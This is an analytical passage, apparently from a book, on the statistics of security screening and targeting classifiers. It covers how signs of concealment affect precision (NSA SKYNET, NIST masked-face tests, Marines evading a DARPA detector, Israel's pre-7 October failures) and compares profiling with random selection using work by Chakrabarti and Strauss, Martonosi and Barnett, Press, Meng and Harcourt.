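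Agencies have tried to use concealment as evidence. The Intercept published two sets of NSA slides about SKYNET, the search for al-Qaeda couriers. One describes the test on seven known couriers, and the other the analysis of bulk call records from major Pakistani phone companies. A slide in the second set lists, under the heading of behaviour, phones with low use or only incoming calls, "excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and frequent disconnection or powering down. The same list includes the machine learning models for couriers, so the analysts evidently used signs of hiding to supplement the learned score.

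They did not necessarily treat those signs as sufficient. The question on another slide is which phones fit certain travel profiles, such as regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore, and also show unusual behaviour, such as frequent handset swapping or powering down. If the agency in the example requires both, and the travel profile fits 18 of the 30 silent targets but only 0.5% of silent non-targets, it selects 18 targets and 100 others. Precision rises from 0.15% to about 15%, but the agency misses the other 12 silent targets.

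That calculation assumes that unusual travel and phone silence are unrelated among innocent people. They may be related, since a trader who drives through mountains with poor coverage will have an unusual route and a phone that keeps dropping off the network. The calculation also assumes that silent people leave a travel record. A phone that is sometimes off still leaves a partial record, but a person who carries no phone leaves none to compare with the travel profile.

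The slides also list ways to connect one phone with another, including shared contacts, shared handsets and pairs of phones that travel together. These links could expose a stand-in with an ordinary history, because he may still meet the people he is working for. The slides show what the NSA considered worth looking for, but they give no miss rate or false alarm rate for any of these rules.

Innocent people in a conflict zone often have the same habits. For example, Human Rights Watch discusses repeated changes of phone or address as possible grounds for suspicion in connection with Lavender. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. A rule that counted changes of address would have raised the scores of people who obeyed. Israel had also cut the power lines into Gaza, its only power station had stopped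 for lack of fuel, and bombing had damaged the phone network. Human Rights Watch points out that people in such an emergency may change numbers or devices because their access to networks keeps changing.

If the share of silent non-targets rises from 2% to 20% while 30% of targets remain silent, the likelihood ratio for silence drops from 15 to 1.5. Selecting everyone who is silent would then include about 200,000 innocent people to reach the same 30 targets. In a total blackout everyone is silent, so the ratio is 1 and silence carries no information. A model that learned in peacetime to treat silence as suspicious would therefore produce far more false alarms in a war, when their consequences are worst.

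Once targets learn that silence raises their scores, an ordinary-looking record becomes more useful to them than a blank one, and some will switch from withdrawal to imitation. Silence then becomes a weaker signal, because fewer targets go silent while innocent people with broken phones still do.

### Masked faces

Face recognition gives the clearest measurements of what happens when part of the data is missing. Officers may use it to find the record that a separate targeting classifier scores. If the match fails, the classifier may receive a blank record or no record.

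In 2020, when the pandemic had led much of the population to wear masks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran its first face recognition tests on masked faces. It drew mask shapes digitally onto photographs and checked whether algorithms submitted voluntarily by developers could match them with unmasked photographs of the same people. Even the best of 89 commercial algorithms developed before the pandemic had error rates between 5% and 50%, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Face Masks Disrupt Facial Recognition Algorithms, NIST Study Finds* (2020). Some algorithms could not process a masked face at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing shows accuracy of face biometric algorithms developed pre pandemic lowered*. However, false matches between different people fell slightly, and NIST concluded that masks did not undermine this aspect of security.

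Face recognition algorithms quickly got better at handling masks. By December 2020 NIST had results for 152 algorithms, 65 of them new, on the same 6.2 million images. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* reports that the best ones had error rates between 2.4% and 5%, comparable to results on unmasked faces in 2017. Some developers had cut their errors by up to a factor of ten. But Route Fifty's *Technology getting better at recognizing masked subjects* (2020) reports that every algorithm submitted after the pandemic began still missed more matches when the face was masked, and that the masks hid about 70% of the face.

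New algorithms could use the information around the eyes and forehead but could not recover what the mask hid. Wide masks caused more errors than round ones, and masks covering the nose caused more than masks worn below it. Red and black masks tended to cause more errors than white or light blue ones, but NIST did not investigate why. Colour shouldn't matter to a system that identifies people by the uncovered part of the face, so the colour effect looks more like a weakness in the models than a loss of data.

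When both photographs showed a masked face, false matches were usually 10 to 100 times more common than when the face in the stored photograph was unmasked. An agency that added masked photographs to its database to miss fewer people could therefore wrongly select many more people.

These results don't show how often a watchlist search would miss someone, because NIST tested one-to-one matching, in which the software compares a face with a single stored photograph, as when someone unlocks a phone. A watchlist search looks for a face in a large database, and a failed match lets a wanted person walk on, whereas a failed match at a passport gate stops an honest traveller until an officer comes over. Nobody in the photographs was trying to avoid recognition, and NIST advised users to test their own software with real masks. The figures are also six years old, and current algorithms may well do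 better.

Failed matches could also reduce the number of targets that a downstream classifier selects. In a rough calculation based on the running example, if 5% of matches fail and the program treats unmatched travellers as average, the number of targets selected falls from 54 to 51. If half fail, it falls to 27. Retraining the classifier would not recover those targets, because it never receives their records.

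### Eight Marines and a person detector

The best-known field trial of deliberate disguise against a learned detector comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). For its Squad X programme, DARPA wanted a system that could warn a squad when people approached. Paul Scharre describes the trial in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells his account. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system so that engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, Marines tried to touch the sensor without being detected. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that eight tried and the system detected none of them.

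Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Any human guard would have noticed at least the somersaults. The box mostly withheld data, since it hid the human outline the detector needed. The tree also hid the outline, and it imitated something the detector was not meant to report. The somersaulting men were in full view, but their postures were absent from the training data, so they exploited a weakness in the model, although they had to change their movement a great deal to do it.

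Eight attempts are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Even if the attempts had been independent, a system that detected 31% of such approaches would have a 5% chance of missing all eight, and they were not fully independent because pairs of Marines used the same trick. The published account also does not report how often the detector found people who simply walked up to it on the seventh day, so there is no baseline. The same Marines probably supplied the training data, in which case they knew more about what the system had learned than most opponents would.

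Still, the Marines defeated the model without calculating anything about it, using methods they worked out in a day with a box and a tree. Scharre warned in 2023 that the trial did not indicate what systems could do by then. A detector trained on a wider range of postures would probably catch the somersaults, which are the easiest of the three tricks to counter. Training on more varied images of people would not help detect a man completely inside a box, because the camera gets no image of a person. The designers would need to treat a moving box as suspicious, or use a sensor that does not depend on the outline, such as a microphone, which might have picked up the Marines' giggling.

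### Hamas before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied fighters broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages, although Israeli intelligence had watched Gaza closely for years. Published accounts concern human analysts and do not report what score, if any, a classifier gave the planners. Still, the attack shows that disguise can contribute greatly to a surprise, and that much can go wrong even without it.

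Some of the data never existed in a form Israel could easily collect. Brown and Cohen, in *Hamas operatives used phone lines installed in tunnels under Gaza*, report that a small cell planned the attack for two years over hardwired phones in the tunnels. Its members met in person and avoided mobile phones and computers. The fighters trained for months but learned of the specific plan only in the last days, so they could not have given it away earlier. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with intelligence Israel shared with the United States. Israeli intelligence had just missed the attack and so had some reason to emphasise how well Hamas hid it, but Israeli troops had found a similar wired system in the West Bank city of Jenin that summer, which makes the account more plausible.

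Israel had also chosen not to collect other data. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios a year earlier because it thought the effort was wasted, according to Deccan Herald's *How years of Israeli failures on Hamas led to a devastating attack*. The military's investigation found that the unit concentrated on senior leaders and, as a deliberate policy, did not actively track lower-ranking commanders or fighters. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* quotes the investigators as saying "We were deaf and blind". Some fighters were not being careful by then. One told interrogators that he had phoned his family to say goodbye, then called his commander to say he was going back for a forgotten grenade launcher.

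A planner who used a tunnel phone and a fighter whose calls nobody recorded would leave the same gap in an intelligence database, although only the planner had disguised himself. Human sources might have filled both gaps, but Israel had few of them in Gaza after Hamas uncovered a botched Israeli intelligence operation in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025).

Other warnings reached Israeli intelligence, but officers discounted them. Israel obtained a version of Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a framework for building up forces rather than something Hamas was about to do. However, DW reports that military intelligence did not know of the plan in May 2021, when Hamas considered using it. The 2018 version was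 apparently more conceptual, which may explain the discrepancy.

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 connected the plan with Hamas's exercises. In an email that the Institute for Defense Analyses reproduces, she warned that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Senior officers dismissed her warnings. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* that the head of the military gave her a certificate of appreciation in October 2026.

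A real signal can look ordinary. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, Hamas activated 45 SIM cards. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, warned in an alert at 3:03 a.m. that this, together with other signs, could point to an offensive. Agents dismissed the signal because a similar number of cards had been activated during the same period a year earlier and no attack had followed. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they judged that 45 new SIM cards were about as common before a quiet week as before an attack, but a comparison with one earlier year is weak evidence for that.

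Training had a similar effect. According to a source close to Hamas, cited in a Reuters account published by The Irish Times (2023), the group spent two years convincing Israel that it did not want a fight while its fighters drilled, often in plain sight. One of Brown and Cohen's sources describes the reaction of those who saw some of the drills: "they always train people like this". If Hamas's routine training already looked like preparation for an attack, the group did not need to disguise its real preparations as something else. It is hard to establish how far Hamas intended this effect, because the source close to the group has an interest in making it look clever.

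The military's investigators counted five warning signs on the last night, and officers found a plausible explanation for each. Explaining signs one at a time can lose most of the evidence they provide together. If five independent signs are each three times as common before an attack as on other nights, each is weak evidence, but all five together are 243 times as common. Seeing all five should raise an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack to about 20%. The true figure would have been lower, because the real signs were not independent (a single exercise could have produced several of them) and there were also reassuring signs, such as an unusually quiet border. Still, several senior officers had received only part of the information, and the investigators thought an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen all of it.

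An expert committee appointed in 2025 to review the military's investigations attributed the surprise mainly to how intelligence was interpreted. It found that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, according to Israel National News. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* quotes its report as describing the intelligence Israel had as "high-quality and exceptional". This finding and the investigators' description of themselves as deaf and blind mostly concern different questions, though they seem to conflict. Israel knew a good deal about what Hamas planned and could do, but much less about when it would act. Investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice in the two years before the attack, and that neither Shin Bet nor military intelligence had noticed.

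Roni Numa, the retired general who leads a separate inquiry into Jericho Wall, has also criticised some units' faith in automation. In Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, he says he was shocked to find serious people who believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the local culture. He does not say that a faulty transcript hid the attack. But a transcript can leave out a tone of voice or a local meaning that a trained listener would catch, and a classifier given only the text could not take it into account.

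## What being selected reveals, and when random selection does better

Someone trying to disguise his behaviour has to guess what will work, because he rarely knows what score the system gives him. A visible check reduces some of that uncertainty. If officers search a driver's car, he learns that his score was probably above the threshold, and if they wave him through, he learns that it was probably below. Security researchers call this probing, and keeping the rule secret does not prevent it.

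Innocent people can learn without trying whether a system has flagged them. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, retell the story of Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive who realised that airport staff were singling him out after they unpacked his bags on trip after trip. Suppose a system selects the 6% of passengers with the highest scores and another 2% at random. A passenger selected once has a 75% chance of being in the high-scoring group. If the system selects him on two trips in a row and his score has not changed, the chance is over 99%.

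When officers also search some passengers at random, a passenger who is searched can put it down to chance. But if they search everyone above the threshold, a passenger they ignore can be sure that he scored below it. That knowledge goes out of date when the agency retrains its model or the passenger's record changes. People also learn from selection only when they notice it. Someone whose file an analyst reads, or whom officers follow discreetly, learns much less than someone whose suitcase they open.

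### The claim about American airports

In a paper for an MIT course, Chakrabarti and Strauss examined the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration put into use in 1999. As far as they could tell from press reports, interviews and leaks, CAPS gave each passenger a threat index based on ticket purchases and flagged the few per cent with the highest index on each flight. It also flagged a few passengers at random, because a White House commission had wanted to avoid singling out any one group.

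"Carnival Booth" claimed that any airport security system that uses profiles to select passengers for extra scrutiny is bound to be less secure than random selection. A group can find out which of its members score low and use them for an attack, while the agency searches mostly other people.

Their calculation assumes that a thorough search stops 75% of attackers, that ordinary screening stops 25%, and that staff can thoroughly search 8% of passengers. If they choose all 8% at random, the share of attackers stopped is

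0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

If the profile chooses 6% and chance chooses 2%, an attacker who knows that he scores low faces only the random part:

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26%

The paper calls this a gap of four percentage points, but its figures give three. If the profile has a chance C of selecting the attacker, the share of attackers stopped is 26% + 0.5C, so the two systems stop the same share when C is 6%.

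Chakrabarti and Strauss chose the detection rates arbitrarily, but the break-even point does not depend on them. It is the share of all passengers whom the profile selects, so a profile beats random selection whenever it selects a larger share of attackers than of passengers overall.

In the hypothetical population of one million people, the threshold of 2.9 selects 54 of the 100 targets, or 18 if all the targets can lower their scores by a point. A random selection of the same number of people would include 0.19 targets on average. Random selection does as well as the classifier only when targets score no higher than the public, and it does better if a group can send someone it knows scores low.

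The claim that profiling must be less secure than random selection is therefore too strong. If the profile selected half of the attackers who know nothing about their scores, it would stop 51% of them. Random selection would do better only if more than 88% of attackers knew they scored low.

### Finite groups and bad news

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied with a model that also covers the attacker's decision whether to go ahead. It has five quantities:

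- C, the chance that the profile rates an attacker as high risk
- r, the share of low-risk passengers whom staff search at random
- p₁, the chance that basic screening stops the attacker
- p₂, the chance that a thorough search stops him
- T, the lowest chance of success that he will accept

An attacker who goes ahead succeeds with probability

(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + [C + (1 − C)r](1 − p₂)

The first part covers attackers who get only the basic screening, and the second covers those who also get the thorough search. If the result is below T, the attacker stays away.

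In this form, the argument for random selection holds only if the group has an unlimited supply of members, their scores are unrelated to one another, and nothing the group learns deters it.

Real groups are finite, and their members know one another. Martonosi and Barnett point out that treating the scores as unrelated assumes that intelligence services can't recognise connections between dangerous people. If each member has a 60% chance of being rated high risk, a group of five has a 92% chance of including at least one person rated low risk when the scores are independent. If the scores always rise and fall together, the chance is only 40%, the same as for one person.

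Their third objection is that probing can bring bad news. They consider a lone attacker who correctly estimates that basic screening would stop him 20% of the time and a thorough search 85% of the time. He has a 60% chance of being rated high risk, there are no random searches, and he will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without knowing his status, he calculates

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%

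and goes ahead. If he first learns his status, there is a 60% chance that the news is bad. His chance of success is then only 15%, so he gives up. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, so his knowledge has made the public safer.

That result depends on where T lies. The table keeps the other figures from the example and changes only T.

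| Lowest chance of success he accepts | Successful attack if he does not know his status | Successful attack if he knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 25% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 0% | 32% |

A determined attacker ignores bad news about his status, while good news gives a cautious one, who would otherwise have stayed at home, the confidence to attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Martonosi and Barnett assume that T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. If we apply that assumption to this example, the average chance of a successful attack rises from 13% to 32% when the attacker learns his status. The example supports their claim, which is only that probing can sometimes prevent an attack, but it gives an agency no reason to welcome probing.

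The September 11 hijackers are poor evidence for either side. CAPS flagged six of the 19, or 32%, although the group had made trial trips. But Martonosi and Barnett note that the hijackers knew the extra screening posed no threat to their plans, so they had little reason to avoid it.

### Better screening for everyone

When random searches are rare, the chance that security stops an attacker who goes ahead is approximately

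Q = p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

Everyone goes through basic screening. The advantage of a thorough search over basic screening, p₂ − p₁, applies only to attackers whom the profile selects.

Martonosi and Barnett guess that the profile selects 50% of attackers, basic screening stops 20% and a thorough search stops 50%. Q, the overall chance of stopping an attacker, is then 35%. Raising Q to 40% would require improving basic screening by five points, what the thorough search adds by ten, or the profile by 17. They therefore favour better screening of everyone, for example with detectors that respond to plastic explosives as well as metal.

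Deterrence can increase the benefit. If T is again equally likely to be anywhere from 25% to 75%, raising Q from 35% to 40% also deters some attackers. The overall chance of a successful attack falls from 52% to 42%, a drop twice as large as the direct effect.

Chakrabarti and Strauss reach the same recommendation from their own figures. If ordinary screening stopped 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection of 8% would stop 42.8% in all, a gain of almost 14 points. The difference between random selection and the profile is far smaller, at three points. Attackers also can't use knowledge of their scores to avoid basic screening. If the profile is certain not to select an attacker, C is zero and, apart from random searches, his whole risk of being caught is p₁.

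The five-point figure assumes that the new equipment improves the thorough search by the same amount, because that search includes the basic one. If the equipment improves detection only for passengers who get just the basic screening, the gain is half as large. The comparison also leaves out cost, and five points of better detection at every checkpoint may cost far more than 17 points of better profiling. Martonosi and Barnett say that nobody knows the key quantities, and they decline to offer their results as policy advice.

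Many uses of a targeting classifier have no equivalent of the metal detector, which checks everyone. An agency that scores 55 million phones does not briefly interview every owner. In such cases p₁ is zero, so detection depends entirely on whom the classifier selects and how well the check on those people works. The recommendation does not help, because there is no universal check to improve.

### Press's square-root rule

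*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, under certain conditions, searching people in proportion to their risk is no better than choosing them at random. Under such a policy, an agency searches someone ten times as often if they are ten times as likely to be a target.

Suppose there is one target among N people, and person i is the target with probability pᵢ. Each check picks person i with probability qᵢ, whether or not officers have checked him before. If he is the target, it takes an average of 1/qᵢ checks to reach him. The expected number of checks is therefore

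μ = Σ pᵢ ÷ qᵢ, where the qᵢ add up to 1

When the q's equal the p's, every term in the sum is 1, so μ equals N. When everyone has the same chance of a check, each qᵢ is 1/N, and μ is again N. Searching in proportion to risk finds the target quickly if he is in the high-risk group, but it repeats so many searches of innocent people in that group that the advantage disappears.

The best rule lies between the two. A blog post, *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, gives the short derivation. Adding the constraint with a multiplier λ and setting the derivative for each qᵢ to zero gives

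−pᵢ ÷ qᵢ² + λ = 0

so qᵢ must be proportional to √pᵢ. Someone 100 times as likely to be the target should face ten times as many checks. The expected number of checks is then (Σ √pᵢ)².

Discover illustrated the result with a group whose members are 100 times as likely as others to be terrorists. Suppose ten people in a population of 1,000 belong to this group. Each has about a 5% chance of being the target, and each of the other 990 has about a 0.05% chance, so the target is almost equally likely to be inside or outside the group. The table gives the average number of checks needed to find the target.

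| Rule | If he is one of the ten | If he is one of the 990 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
| Square root of risk | 109 | 1,090 | 597 |
| Each person once, highest risk first | 5.5 | 505.5 | 254 |

The last row shows how much the results depend on assuming that the checkpoint has no memory of whom it has already checked. Press uses the term "authoritarian strategy" for checking each person once, in order of risk, and sets it aside because a government may have moral or practical reasons not to list and screen its whole population. Even without a profile, checking each person once in a random order takes 500.5 checks on average, fewer than the square-root rule needs without memory.

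Whether an agency can rely on its record of past checks depends on what each check establishes. A lorry search that finds nothing on Monday clears only that journey, and the same driver may be carrying drugs on Friday. An investigation that finds no sign of a plot may clear someone for longer, although their intentions can change.

The other main assumption is that the probabilities are correct. If the people outside the group of ten are more dangerous than the model estimates, the column for the 990 matters more. When the target is always one of the 990, the square-root rule needs 1,090 checks and random selection needs 1,000. The rule is therefore a reasonable hedge against a bad model, because it needs 9% more checks than random selection when the profile is completely misleading and 40% fewer when the profile is right.

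Press also considers searches that do not always expose the target. If a search of person i works with probability sᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ ÷ sᵢ). Someone whom a search would expose only a quarter of the time should therefore be searched twice as often as an equally likely target whom a search would always expose.

### One chance or many

Press published a second article on the subject in 2010. His university, UT Austin, announced it in *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), which reports his claim that racial profiling finds terrorists no better than uniform random sampling. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found two problems with the article.

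The first was a small mathematical error. When an agency can check many people in each round, the formula can give somebody a probability above 1. In the correct version, the agency checks the highest-risk people with certainty and applies the square-root rule to the rest.

The second problem was more serious. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, points out that Press minimised the time it takes to find the target. That makes sense if the target keeps coming back until he is caught. But an attacker who means to blow up a plane passes the checkpoint with his bomb only once, so security staff need the highest possible chance of stopping him then. The best rule for that is to check the highest-risk people, as many as capacity allows.

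Meng's example has 880 people and enough staff to check 220 of them each round. Forty people each have a 1% chance of being the attacker, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and 640 each have a 0.016% chance. The table extends his figures to multiple rounds and shows the probability that the attacker is never checked.

| Rule | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 220 highest-risk people | 15% | 15% | 15% |
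| Square root of risk | 34% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Everyone equally likely | 75% | 24% | 0.3% |

Checking only the 220 highest risks works best when there is one chance to catch a target, but it never reaches a target outside that group, however often he returns. A fixed threshold has the same problem. Random selection starts badly but ends up the best of these three methods, because anyone who keeps returning is eventually selected. The square-root rule is best at five rounds.

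Meng proves more generally that the best rule approaches uniform random selection as the number of rounds grows without limit. So the choice between a profile and random checks depends partly on the crime, because officers get many chances to catch a courier who crosses the border every week but only one to catch a suicide bomber. Like Press, Meng assumes the probabilities are correct and ignores adaptation, which he names as one of the complications a serious model would need to include.

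### Deterrence and displacement

These calculations assume a fixed number of targets, but searches also affect how many people offend. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the law professor Bernard Harcourt argues that profiling can increase crime even when the profile is accurate. If police concentrate on one group, they search everyone else less, so some people outside the group commit crimes that the fear of being caught would otherwise have prevented.

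Whether crime rises depends on how strongly each group's offending responds to policing, which economists call its elasticity. Suppose a population has a majority of 800,000 people, of whom 1% offend, and a minority of 200,000, of whom 2% offend. Police search 5% of each group, 50,000 people in all, and every search of an offender reveals the offence. They catch 600 of the 12,000 offenders.

The police now move 10,000 searches from the majority to the minority. If each search deters an average of 0.1 offenders in the majority and 0.05 in the minority, the number of offenders rises to 12,500. The police catch about 690 of them. Their miss rate falls from 95% to 94.5%, but they miss about 400 more offenders than before.

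If instead each search deters 0.3 offenders in the minority, the total falls to 10,000 and the police catch about 440. Arrests therefore rise under the harmful policy and fall under the useful one, so an agency that judged its classifier by arrests would make the wrong decision about both.

Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, notes that this argument is related to the one about airports but doesn't require offenders to coordinate, only to be somewhat sensitive to the risk of being caught. He adds that in most real cases nobody knows the elasticities, which measure this sensitivity. Harcourt acknowledges that American data on police searches do not measure them. Moskos finds the argument more intriguing in theory than in practice, and doubts that offenders weigh risks as rationally as it assumes.

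Some evidence does support targeting by risk. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* finds that police officers respond only slightly to risk when deciding whom to frisk for weapons, and still frisk the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could recover almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. This estimate assumes that people would carry weapons as before, which Harcourt questions. Still, when existing searches are this poorly targeted, better targeting could avoid many of them before any change in behaviour cancelled the benefit.

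Deterrence may also just move the harm elsewhere. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, reviews studies of this displacement in terrorism. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings rose by a larger proportion. Better protection for American embassies reduced attacks on them for a while, but assassinations increased. These studies compare trends before and after a change, so other events at the time may explain part of the difference.

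Screening everyone with metal detectors, as Martonosi and Barnett favour, can push attackers towards other targets just as profiling can. They mention this problem only in passing, as a caveat to any successful measure against terrorism. An attacker who goes elsewhere counts as a success for the checkpoint, but the government is trying to protect the whole country, and another agency may then miss him.

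Displacement can also change who carries out an attack. Harcourt cites anecdotal evidence from Israel that suicide bombers were at first mostly young, militant Muslim men but later included more secular Palestinians, women and teenage girls. He concludes that there is no empirical evidence that ethnic profiling works against terrorism or that it makes things worse.

### Randomised patrols

An agency can also randomise where it looks. Schneier (2007), in *Randomness at Airport Security*, welcomed a Newsweek report that Los Angeles International Airport had begun using a program called ARMOR to choose where police placed their checkpoints. The aim was to frustrate plotters watching the airport for patterns.

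The choice should be random but weighted, as a small example shows. An airport has two terminals and one patrol, which stops any attack at the terminal it is guarding. An unopposed attack would do three units of harm at the large terminal and one at the small terminal. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, an attacker who has noticed this goes to the small one and does one unit of harm. If the patrol tosses a fair coin each day, he goes to the large terminal and does an average of 1.5 units. If the patrol chooses at random each day but gives the large terminal a three-in-four chance, he does an average of 0.75 units at either terminal.

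The best plan is to guard the large terminal 75% of the time. An attack on either terminal then does an average of 0.75 units of harm. Knowing the percentages doesn't help the attacker, because he needs to know where the patrol is today. If he can see where it is and act immediately, the advantage of randomizing disappears. Random patrols therefore work best against people who have to plan ahead.

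Newsweek's report, written when the program was new, shows that a major airport adopted the idea. It contains no evaluation of the program and no evidence that the program prevented an attack. Such evidence would be hard to get from one airport, because most airports go for years without an attack regardless of how they patrol.

### When a mixed rule is best

The same reasoning applies when an organisation can choose whom to send. Suppose it has an experienced member with a high score and a novice with a low score. If officers do not search them, the experienced member succeeds 80% of the time and the novice 40%. A fifth of all travellers have high scores, officers can search a fifth of travellers, and every search works.

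If officers search everyone with a high score, they stop the experienced member, so the organisation sends the novice, who succeeds 40% of the time. If officers ignore the scores, the organisation sends the experienced member, who succeeds 64% of the time. Officers do best by mixing the two approaches, searching 56% of high scorers and 11% of low scorers, which gives either member a 36% chance of success.

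Under this mixture, being ignored no longer proves that someone has a low score, because officers let 44% of high scorers through. Searching high scorers any more often would be a waste, since the organisation would send the novice instead. This reasoning depends on the organisation being able to switch between members and having a fairly good idea of the search rates.

Adding random searches helps less when officers can search only a small part of the population. If high scorers are 1% of travellers and officers can search 1%, the best mixture reduces the chance of success only from 40% to 39.8%. The remaining searches are spread over so many low scorers that each has only about a 0.5% chance of being searched, which will hardly worry anyone.

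Mixing random checks with checks of the highest scores can also beat either rule alone when targets return several times, as in the five-round case, or when the agency doubts its model. With Press's figures, the square-root rule needs fewer checks than random selection unless the profile is misleading more than about 82% of the time. Checking the highest scores is best if the model is reasonably accurate and targets make one attempt without knowing their scores. Purely random selection is best only if nearly all targets know how to stay below the threshold, or if they return so often that even a small chance of a check eventually catches them.

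If an agency can check 500 people out of a million, the 500 with the highest scores include about 38 of the 100 targets. If it used 50 of those checks on people chosen at random from the whole million, it would miss about one more target per round of screening, and the random checks would find a target only once in about 200 rounds. Random checks at that scale are therefore more useful for measuring what the classifier misses than for finding targets.

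## What existing records can and cannot say about missed cases

At a threshold of 2.9, the agency in the hypothetical population of one million people checks 1,920 people and finds 54 targets. If it never checks anyone below the threshold and has no other source, this is all it knows:

| | Targets | Non-targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and checked | 54 | 1,866 | 1,920 |
| Not selected | unknown | unknown | 998,080 |

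The top row is enough to calculate precision, but the miss rate needs the whole "Targets" column, and the agency has only half of it. The miss rate is 0% if none of the unselected people are targets, 46% if 46 are, 90% if 500 are, and 99.995% in the absurd case where all of them are. The records would look the same in every case, so they set no useful upper limit. Common sense rules out the absurd case, but it can seldom distinguish 46 missed targets from 500.

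A lack of recorded missed cases does not mean that there were none. According to Martonosi and Barnett, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers, once described people who got only the basic screening as "innocent" travellers who "clearly pose no threat of terrorism". That description would be accurate only if the system selected every terrorist for extra screening.

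A long period without attacks can create the same confidence, even though the reason may be that hardly anyone tried. By September 2001, the United States had gone more than ten years without a domestic hijacking or bombing of an airliner. Many people in aviation security took this as confirmation that screening worked, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, although auditors had been documenting serious weaknesses at checkpoints for twenty years.

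### What a count of successful checks shows

TSA's behaviour detection programme left records with the same gap. According to *Aviation Security* (2010), a review by Congress's auditor, GAO, officers watched airport queues and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. They referred anyone above a threshold for questioning and a search, and anyone who then passed a further threshold to the police. TSA had set the points by professional judgement, so officers were applying a written rule by eye, not using a learned model.

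Between May 2004 and August 2008, about 2 billion passengers boarded at airports in the programme. Officers referred 151,943 of them and sent 14,104 of those to the police, who arrested 1,083. If a target is anyone the police would arrest, precision was 0.7%. But 39% of the arrests were for being in the country illegally and 19% were on outstanding warrants. Officials told GAO they did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. If a target is someone planning an attack, the records therefore contain no confirmed success.

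They are even less informative about misses. If the police would have arrested one in a million of the passengers not referred, officers missed about 2,000 people, or 65% of the total. If the figure was one in 100,000, they missed about 20,000, or 95%. The referral database held no data on passengers who were not referred, so it could not show which rate was closer to the truth.

TSA also counted the prohibited items its officers found, although it told GAO that people often carry them by mistake. One official cited staffing levels as a measure of performance, saying that more officers meant more security.

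### Selective labels and verification bias

An agency learns the truth only about people whom somebody selected and checked. Computer scientists call this the "selective labels" problem, and medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". Doctors give an expensive, definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on a cheaper one. Patients whom the cheaper test missed may never get a diagnosis, so that test looks more sensitive than it is.

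The same thing happens if tip-offs lead the agency in the example to three of the 46 targets it missed. Its files then contain 57 known targets, and the classifier selected 54 of them. The miss rate among known targets is 5%, while the true rate is still 46%. Tests on omitted cases, such as the test with the seven couriers, and tests on later cases have the same error.

The labels for people who were selected can also be wrong. GAO found that police at some airports answered behaviour detection officers' calls far more often than at others. Police could also decide whether to question a passenger or check their background. If there was no arrest, TSA's operations centre was supposed to search three databases for the passenger's name, but airlines had already screened passengers against two of them. Someone recorded as a false alarm may therefore not have been checked properly.

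Better use of records can correct some of these mistakes. TSA told GAO about a man who tried to board with a handgun twice in two weeks, at different airports. Screeners found the gun both times, but he gave a believable explanation and went free. Intelligence analysts later connected the two reports, and police arrested him at home. This worked because both incidents had been reported, but there is no such report for a passenger whom nobody stops.

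### Correcting for who was checked

If officers check some people below the threshold, the agency can try to correct for the rest. Begg and Greenes (1983) published the standard method for medical tests in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. It divides people into groups by their recorded information, finds the share of targets among those checked in each group, and applies that share to the whole group:

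estimated targets = sum over groups of (people in group × targets found ÷ people checked)

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 lorries pass a checkpoint. Officers search all 1,000 with high scores. They also search some with low scores, concentrating on refrigerated lorries.

| Group | Lorries | Searched | Smugglers found | Estimated smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
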